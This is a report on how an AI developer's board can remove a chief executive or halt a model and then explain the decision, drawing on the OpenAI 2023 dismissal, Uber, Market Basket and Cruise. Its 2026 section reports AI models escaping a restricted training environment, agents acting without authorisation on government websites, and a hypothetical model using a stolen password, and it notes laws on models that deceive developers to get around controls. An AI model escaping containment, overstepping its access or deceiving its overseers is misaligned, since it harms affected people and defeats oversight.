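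The directors of OpenAI's company may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters. They could argue that dismissing a chief executive for hiding a dangerous test result was such a matter. But if they dismissed him for misleading them about several subjects, some unrelated to safety, they might also have to weigh the shareholders' losses. Their lawyer should settle whether the dismissal is a safety matter before the vote, because the answer affects which reasons they record.

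### What happens after a change of leader

Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2004) studied more than 1,300 changes of chief executive at large American companies between 1971 and 1994. Profitability fell before the change and improved afterwards, with larger improvements at companies whose boards were mostly outsiders. Share prices also rose on average when companies announced the change. However, Schepker and colleagues (2017) combined earlier research on about 13,500 successions and found that performance suffered in the short term and that changing the chief executive had no direct effect on it in the long term.

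These results suggest that removing a leader does not usually ruin a company. But they measure profits and share prices rather than safety, and most of the companies studied could replace their staff more easily than an AI developer can replace its leading researchers.

There is less evidence on whether planning helps. Behn and colleagues (2006) studied companies whose chief executives had died in office, a useful test because poor company performance seldom causes such deaths. Companies that took longer to name a successor did worse afterwards. Ballinger and Marcel (2010) found that companies that appointed an interim chief executive performed worse and were more likely to fail later, especially if the interim leader was not also the board's chair. Both studies probably overestimate the harm from delay, because companies in trouble may find it harder to recruit a permanent leader.

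An interim leader who wants the permanent job may also be tempted to exaggerate their success. Chen and colleagues (2015) found that interim chief executives tended to adjust company accounts to make profits look better. At an AI developer, such a person might play down a bad safety result. The board can reduce the temptation by choosing someone who has agreed not to seek the post permanently.

### How investors forced out Uber's founder

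Travis Kalanick co-founded Uber, controlled a large share of its votes and had the right to fill several seats on its board. In February 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, wrote publicly that she had been sexually harassed there and that managers had ignored her complaints. The company hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm to investigate its culture. In June the board accepted all his recommendations, and two days later Kalanick announced that he was taking leave.

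Kalanick's leave had no end date, and Uber named no interim chief executive. More than a dozen executives were to run the company together, and Kalanick said he would be available for the most strategic decisions. A week later, two partners from Benchmark, an early investor, brought him a letter from five large shareholders demanding his resignation. The five shareholders together reportedly held about 40% of the votes. He resigned that evening, after hours of argument, but stayed on the board.

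More than 1,000 employees, less than a tenth of the workforce, signed a petition for Kalanick's return. Uber spent two months without a chief executive before the board chose Dara Khosrowshahi, who ran the travel company Expedia. In August, Benchmark sued Kalanick over his right to appoint directors. In September, he filled two empty board seats without consulting the other directors. The dispute ended only when the board approved an investment by the Japanese company SoftBank that took away the founders' extra votes.

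Kalanick's removal lasted because Uber's major investors wanted him gone, whereas OpenAI's largest investor offered to hire Altman. Uber's staff also had less power than OpenAI's. Drivers could keep using the app whoever ran Uber, but an AI developer can lose much of its value if a few hundred researchers leave. The months of conflict over board seats might have been shorter if the investors had made Kalanick give up his seat and appointment rights when he resigned.

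### Dismissal or leave

Market Basket's boards used both methods on Arthur T. Demoulas, who began running the chain in 2008. The chain employs over 30,000 people in New England. In 2014 Demoulas's cousins gained control of the board and dismissed him. Employees walked out, customers stayed away and all the stores eventually closed. The company came close to bankruptcy before Demoulas and his three sisters bought out their cousins for $1.6 billion and he returned.

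By 2025 the sisters had also lost patience with Demoulas, and three independent directors formed a majority of the board. In January, without first discussing it with the board, one of the three asked a possible interim leader whether he would serve. In May the three directors hired lawyers and three public relations firms, then formed a committee that excluded a director they thought would warn Demoulas. The committee suspended Demoulas on full pay, together with his two children, his brother-in-law and his chief lieutenants, while a law firm investigated. The investigators interviewed directors and 24 current and former employees, and reported that he had probably planned another walkout. The board dismissed him in September, after mediation failed.

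Demoulas hired a publicist, whose campaign published the directors' contact details, and the directors received death threats. Two of his lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to rally employees. But the company is performing well without him, according to Laster, who upheld both the suspension and the dismissal.

The leave gave the directors three months to gather evidence, and Demoulas's actions during that time strengthened the case against him. His sisters, who held about 60% of the shares, also supported the directors, so the leave was not the only reason they succeeded. The investigation was less independent than it looked, because the firm that carried it out had helped prepare the suspension and later represented the directors in court.

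Placing the chief executive on leave is usually the better first step for an AI developer's board if the facts are disputed and someone else can run the company, because the board can reverse it. But staff who know the board can reverse the decision have more reason to press for that. Some contracts also treat a suspension as a dismissal, which lets the executive depart with a large payment. If the directors have conclusive evidence, leave only prolongs the uncertainty.

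A chief executive's leave should, unlike Kalanick's, have an end date, a named acting leader and no role for him in any decision. The board should keep paying him, tell him when it will hear his side and say whether he may contact employees.

### What to prepare

Whether the board chooses leave or dismissal, it needs five things before the vote:

- A successor who has agreed to serve, knows the main reasons for the decision and will support it publicly. OpenAI's directors had a successor who would not do this. A second candidate is worth having in case the first withdraws.
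- A lawyer who works only for the outside directors. The lawyer drafts the resolutions and checks the bylaws, the executive's contract and whether he must give up his board seat.
- Control of systems and accounts. Two trusted people should be able to cut off his access to bank accounts, model weights, cloud computing and the company's public announcements within minutes of the vote.
- The likely positions of the main investors and computing suppliers. Directors can learn a lot from the contracts without alerting anyone, such as whether a supplier may suspend its service or hire the company's researchers.
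- Terms for staff. Employees will want to know at once whether their pay, shares and any planned share sale are safe. The directors need to confirm that they have the money and authority to keep whatever they promise.

Most of this belongs in an ordinary emergency plan, because a company would also need it if its chief executive fell ill. Updating the plan every year lets a board prepare without revealing any intention to remove the chief executive. The positions of investors and staff are harder to settle in advance, since they depend on who the board removes and why.

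### Whom to tell, and when

Secrecy gives the chief executive less time to resist, but it also keeps directors from finding out whether their evidence is sound and whether anyone will support them. The cases give examples of both kinds of failure:

| Company | What the chief executive knew beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Allegro, 2012 | His job was in danger, but not when the vote would come | The dismissal held |
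| QLess, 2019 | A director had told him to resign | He dismissed the company's president and put his father on the board, but lost his job weeks later |
| Uber, 2017 | Investors gave him a few hours | He resigned but fought over board seats for months |
| Market Basket, 2025 | The directors had given him a list of demands nine months earlier | The suspension and dismissal held |

These cases are too few to show which approach works best, and most became public because somebody sued. But they suggest that directors can warn a chief executive about his conduct without telling him when they will vote. At Allegro and Market Basket, the chief executive had a chance to change, and the directors learned how he responded to criticism. At QLess, most directors already wanted Bäcker out when one of them told him to resign. Before they could vote, he ended their majority by giving his father the seat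 of a director who supported his dismissal.

Each extra person who knows about the plan to remove a chief executive makes a leak more likely. If each person has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 23% with five people and 64% with 20. Directors should first consult the people whose answers could change the decision, starting with the lawyer and the most important witnesses. They should approach the successor a few days before the vote, so that the board can still call it off if the successor refuses.

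The board will find it harder to decide when to tell the largest investor and the main computing supplier. Either could warn the chief executive if told early, or defeat the decision if it first hears the news from the press. A call an hour or two before the announcement gives them little time to organise opposition and lets the successor speak to them directly. If the company is listed, its lawyer must first get their agreement to keep the news confidential and not to trade on it. If the decision would fail without one partner's support, an hour before the announcement is too late, and the directors have to risk asking for that support before they vote.

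## Explaining the decision afterwards

Even if a board votes lawfully and has a successor ready, it still depends on people who took no part in the decision. Employees can leave, customers can cancel and regulators can intervene. Most of them will first judge the decision by a short public statement.

### What OpenAI's board said in 2023

OpenAI's statement of 17 November (OpenAI, 2023) gave one reason for dismissing Altman: he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The statement gave no examples or dates, and it did not mention that the directors had decided without hearing from him.

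Parts of the statement soon proved wrong. It anticipated a "seamless transition" under Murati and said that Brockman would stay at the company, but he resigned that evening.

Staff asked for a fuller explanation at a company meeting that afternoon. One asked Sutskever whether this was a coup, and he replied that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Executives pressed the directors for examples of Altman's dishonesty. According to press accounts from that week, the directors refused, citing legal reasons. They also had a practical reason, since most of the examples in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, who did not want her staff to know.

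Microsoft reportedly learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. The next day, employees got their clearest explanation of the weekend from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who had not voted on the decision. He told staff that it had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, safety or security, and called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

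Outsiders guessed at the board's reasons, and one rumour was that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that Toner rejected this idea in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright, and that the board had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". The directors knew firsthand how they had learned about ChatGPT, so they could have given that example in November 2023 without exposing Murati.

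### What the WilmerHale summary found

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. They chose the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal, according to an update from OpenAI (2023). The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. It kept the full report private (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

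According to the summary, the November statement had accurately described the old board's decision and reasons. The directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or letting Altman respond. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

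Both sides could find support in the summary. It finds that the directors gave their real reasons, but does not say whether Altman had misled them. It also does not say that the dismissal was unjustified, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring it. The finding that the directors made no full inquiry is hard to reconcile with the November statement, which described a "deliberative review process".

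The passage on safety is harder to assess. McCauley later testified that disputes over safety reviews had contributed to her decision. Her testimony is consistent with the passage if the directors worried that Altman was misinforming them about safety, rather than that a particular product was dangerous. Only the full report could show how WilmerHale treated those disputes. Good Morning America's *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (2024) still called his exit "unexplained" on the day the summary appeared.

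### Disclosing bad news first

Lawyers have long advised clients to reveal damaging facts before an opponent does, a tactic known as stealing thunder. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) found that mock jurors were less likely to convict when the defence, rather than the prosecution, was first to mention the defendant's earlier convictions.

Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) applied the idea to companies. Students who read about a company's crisis found the company more credible when it had revealed the crisis itself than when someone else had. Those who found it more credible also thought the crisis was less serious. Claeys and colleagues (2016) found that people paid less attention to later bad publicity if the company had already told them about the problem, which may explain the effect.

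The effect has limits. In an earlier experiment, Arpan and Pompper (2003) found that journalists also rated a company's spokesperson as more credible when the company disclosed first, but became more interested in the story. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that the benefit disappeared in mock trials when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the defence was using the tactic on them.

This research applies fairly directly to a halt, where a company reveals a fault in its own model. It applies less well to a dismissal, because the bad news is about someone else, who will respond. But the directors can still disclose their own weak points before others do. OpenAI's board could have said on 17 November that it had not yet heard Altman's side and explained why. Instead, employees learned this from people who opposed the decision.

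### Matching the response to the blame

The communication researcher Timothy Coombs developed the most widely used theory of how organisations should respond to a crisis. It sorts crises by how much responsibility the public assigns to the organisation. An organisation that is a victim, for example of a false rumour, can deny the charge. After an accident, the organisation can explain that it did not intend the harm and could not fully control events. If it could have prevented the harm, it should apologise and compensate the people affected.

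The evidence supports the first half of this theory better than the second. Ma and Zhan (2016) combined the experiments and found a strong correlation between responsibility and reputation (about −0.5) and a much weaker one between a well-matched response and reputation (about 0.2). Claeys, Cauberghe and Vyncke (2010) tested every combination of three crisis types and three responses on 316 consumers. Apologies and compensation worked best overall, and matching the response to the crisis type made no significant difference.

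A board therefore shouldn't expect the wording of its explanation to rescue it if people believe the board caused the trouble. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff blamed the directors rather than Altman for endangering the company. Under Coombs's theory, the directors should have apologised for how they had acted. They could have done so while standing by their reasons, although no experiment has tested that combination on a workforce threatening to leave.

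### Apologies, denials and silence

Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004) studied accusations against individuals. Participants played managers hiring a tax accountant. They learned from a recorded interview that the applicant had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her last job. Some heard that she hadn't understood the tax rules (a failure of competence), and others that she had done it on purpose to please a client (a failure of integrity). She then either apologised or denied responsibility.

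When the charge concerned competence, participants trusted the accused woman more if she apologised, but when it concerned integrity, they trusted her more if she denied it. People seem to accept that someone can learn a skill, but treat one dishonest act as a sign of lasting character, so an apology for dishonesty mostly confirms the charge. In a second experiment, participants later received evidence of her guilt or innocence. When the evidence showed that she was guilty, they trusted her more if she had apologised than if she had denied the charge.

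Ferrin and colleagues (2007) added a third response, reticence, in which the accused declined to confirm or deny the charge and asked people to suspend judgement. People did not do so, and reticence worked about as badly as an apology after an integrity charge and about as badly as a denial after a competence charge.

These experiments tested what the accused should say, and a board is the accuser, but they still help predict what the board will face. A chief executive accused of dishonesty has strong reasons to deny it, and the denial will probably work on the first day, because employees will have heard only the charge and the answer. The denial will harm him if the board then produces good evidence, so the directors need that evidence before they make the charge.

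Critics soon accuse the board too, usually of mishandling the process. This is mainly a charge of incompetence, and in experiments an apology restored trust after such charges better than a denial or silence did. However, the participants rated a stranger's trustworthiness after a few minutes, without years of loyalty to the accused or shares that depended on the outcome.

### Cruise in October 2023

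Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's first public statement accurately blamed the human driver and said its own car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". It left out the dragging, which most of the company didn't yet know about. By the next day more than 100 employees knew, but the company kept giving journalists the same statement and showed some of them a video that ended before the car moved again.

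On 3 October Cruise's staff met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the federal road safety agency NHTSA and other officials. They played or tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. Nobody from Cruise said to the officials that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left this out.

The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Two days later it halted its driverless cars across the country. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive and co-founder, resigned in November. In December the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter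 of its staff.

In January 2024 Cruise published the report of Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it had hired to investigate. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. They found no proof that employees had set out to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, mistaken judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Senior managers had been so intent on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact that they neglected the second part of the accident. Staff who met regulators had relied on the video to "speak for itself".

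Cruise later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

Nobody can tell how much of this followed from the omission. The dragging was itself a safety fault, and the DMV might have suspended the permits anyway. But Cruise lost the chance to propose a halt itself. It could have described the dragging in one plain sentence on 3 October. If it had done so and withdrawn the cars until engineers had fixed the software, regulators would have had less reason to doubt everything else it told them.

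The case also shows why a board can't leave the explanation to the people defending the product. Each of Cruise's statements to the press contained true facts, and the person approving it could believe they were being honest. A director checking it would have needed to ask what a regulator would be angry to learn later.

### How OpenAI announced its pauses in 2026

OpenAI told the public about its first connection to the Hugging Face break-in one day after its staff made the link. It took longer to tell people about most of its later decisions:

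| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff linked the break-in to OpenAI's models | 20 July | 21 July |
| Two-week pause in some training | Before 18 August | 18 August, after it had ended |
| Second pause began | 20 September | 25 September |
| Company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Date not public | 28 September, after a newspaper report |
| Training resumed | 1 October | 23 October |

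The August post was the most informative of these announcements. OpenAI gave the date it began to suspect that Astra was dangerous, described its new controls and estimated how much computing power they required. It also said which work remained on hold, a point Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported prominently. It promised a technical report within weeks and published one eight days later.

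Some readers still doubted OpenAI. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai quoted people who asked how outsiders could verify that the company had strengthened its security. Others wondered whether developers would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. The company can't fully answer that suspicion by releasing more detail, because it chooses what to release, but an outside evaluator who has seen the evidence could.

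The timing of OpenAI's second pause, in September, confused people about its cause. The company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). Readers could easily assume that the agents' behaviour had led to the pause. OpenAI's incident report instead linked it to a model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

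Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal had already broken the story, according to Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), so OpenAI lost some of the benefit of speaking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

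Scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but found the explanation lacking in detail. OpenAI had said that the model missed a standard without saying what the standard was. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that OpenAI had not publicly defined the behaviour it was worried about, and asked for independent oversight of such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that nobody outside the company could tell how likely the model was to cause harm.

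The 22 days between resuming training and announcing it are the hardest to defend. On 25 September OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but the public had no way of knowing when OpenAI thought it had met that condition. Anyone who read the news in mid-October could reasonably have believed that the most capable models were still on hold. The announcement came a day after METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Reuters. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

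OpenAI may have had a good reason to withhold some details. While testing its defences, it found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and describing the flaw before users could install a fix would have helped attackers. But the company could have announced on 1 October, without mentioning Brotli, that training had resumed. Restarting training is riskier than halting it, so outsiders need to hear about a restart at least as quickly as about a halt.

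### Whom a developer must tell by law

Laws on AI incidents now set minimum deadlines for telling governments:

| Place | In force | Deadline for a report | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
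| European Union | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Union's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, gives more exact deadlines. A company should send its first report within two days after a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days after a death and 15 days after other serious harm.

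Reporting laws are often clearer about deadlines than about which events count. California's Senate Bill 53 covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and harm from catastrophic risks. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the July break-in met that definition. The EU's AI Act excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market, so it might not cover a prototype that nobody planned to release, even if the prototype attacked a real company.

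A board that waits for its lawyers to settle whether an event must be reported may miss the deadline. Reporting an event that turns out not to qualify is usually less harmful than reporting late. The board should state in the report which facts are uncertain, because a false report can be an offence in itself, as it was for Cruise.

None of these laws requires a company to explain a halt to the public, and California keeps incident reports out of its public records. The laws also don't cover the dismissal of a chief executive. If OpenAI sells shares to the public, US securities rules will require it to announce such a departure within four business days, but not to give the reason.

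### The case for saying little

Lawyers often advise boards to announce a dismissal in only two sentences. Further detail can prompt a lawsuit, expose a witness or turn out to be wrong. A named executive may be innocent, and directors who give detailed reasons find it harder to change their minds. When a board announces a halt, details about a security flaw can help an attacker.

These are good reasons to withhold particular facts but weaker reasons to give no explanation, because people draw conclusions from silence. Suppose employees think the board is equally likely to have strong or weak evidence. If boards with strong evidence give examples 80% of the time, and boards with weak evidence do so 20% of the time, silence should lower employees' estimate of the chance that the evidence is strong from 50% to 20%. If lawyers keep most boards quiet, and the figures are instead 30% and 10%, the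 estimate should fall only to 44%. A company that announces, when no dismissal is expected, that it never discusses dismissals would therefore lose less of its employees' confidence by staying silent later.

The legal argument for vagueness is also weaker than it looks. In American law, a true statement isn't defamatory. A well-known figure such as Altman would have to prove that the directors knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it. Courts generally protect an opinion when the speaker gives the true facts behind it, but an opinion that implies undisclosed facts can be defamatory. So saying only that a chief executive was "not consistently candid" is not clearly safer than adding an example the directors have checked.

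Legal privilege also does not require silence about the facts. It protects what directors and their lawyers tell each other in order to get legal advice. A director who says she learned about a product launch from Twitter reveals none of that advice. But if she says the board's lawyers found the chief executive dishonest, a court may decide that the board has given up some of its protection.

OpenAI's statement criticised Altman enough to make him and his supporters fight back, but gave neutral employees nothing they could check. The directors could have announced a change of leadership without criticising him, or supported their criticism with examples. Because so much of their evidence was unchecked, a temporary leave with a neutral explanation would have suited them better than either option. Even a full explanation might not have prevented the revolt.

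### A plan for the first two days

The four directors whose model may have used a stolen password have voted to withdraw it for 48 hours from everyone except hospitals without a substitute. The people who could come to harm should hear first, and the public should hear before the news leaks:

| Time after the vote | Who hears | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The hospitals, and the owner of the password if the company knows who it is | How to protect themselves, and whether they keep access |
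| 30 minutes | Regulators | The worst known fact in plain words, and a list of what is still uncertain |
| One hour | Staff | The same facts, with a director present to answer questions |
| One hour | Other customers and the main investors | When access might return, and whom to call |
| Two hours | The public | A written statement |
| 48 hours | Everyone above | The findings so far and the result of the next vote |

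The public statement could read:

> We have withdrawn the model for 48 hours, except from hospitals that have no substitute. A customer reported that the model used a stolen password, but we have not confirmed this. Our safety tests covered an earlier version, so they cannot show whether the report is true. We are searching the model's logs for similar events. If the customer was mistaken, we will restore access. If we confirm the report or find another case, the board will vote on a longer halt. We will publish our findings on Thursday at noon, even if the search is unfinished.

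The sentence about the safety tests belongs in the statement because it is embarrassing. If the company left it out, a journalist or former employee could reveal the information later, and the company would look as if it had hidden it. The statement leaves out how the model got the password and who is working on the repair, because nobody outside the company needs those details yet.

A statement about a chief executive needs more checking. The directors can sort their evidence by how they know it, as OpenAI's could have done in 2023:

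| Allegation against Altman | How the directors knew | Use in a public statement |
|---|---|---|
| He did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release | From their own experience | Yes |
| He did not tell the board that he owned the startup fund | They found out by asking | Yes, after checking the ownership records and minutes |
| He misreported the legal department's view on GPT-4 Turbo | From Murati, through Sutskever's memo | Only if Jason Kwon confirmed it |
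| Y Combinator pushed him out for similar behaviour | From Lightcap, through Murati and Sutskever | No |

Employees might have found the two usable examples too minor to justify a dismissal. If the directors had written the statement before they voted, they could have shown it to their lawyer and one trusted outsider and learned how weak the public case would look. They could then have looked for better evidence or chosen leave instead of dismissal.

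Directors can often tell staff somewhat more than they tell the public. Many American courts protect an employer who, in good faith, tells employees something they need to know, though the employer can lose that protection by acting with malice or telling too many people. The directors should still assume a journalist will have the internal message within the hour, so it must not contradict the public one. If they negotiate an exit agreement, they should keep the right to repeat their published reasons.

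For a leave of absence, the statement should set out the terms of the leave, who is investigating, and what would bring the executive back, such as a finding that he had given the board the disputed information after all. For a dismissal, the statement should not hint that the board might reconsider, because that invites a campaign to make it do so. The directors can instead promise to correct any stated fact that proves wrong.

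Somebody has to be responsible for those corrections. For the first two days, one director could check every statement in use against the latest findings, with the power to withdraw any of them without waiting for a meeting. Cruise's press staff were still sending out the account of the braking after colleagues had watched the car drag the woman along the road.
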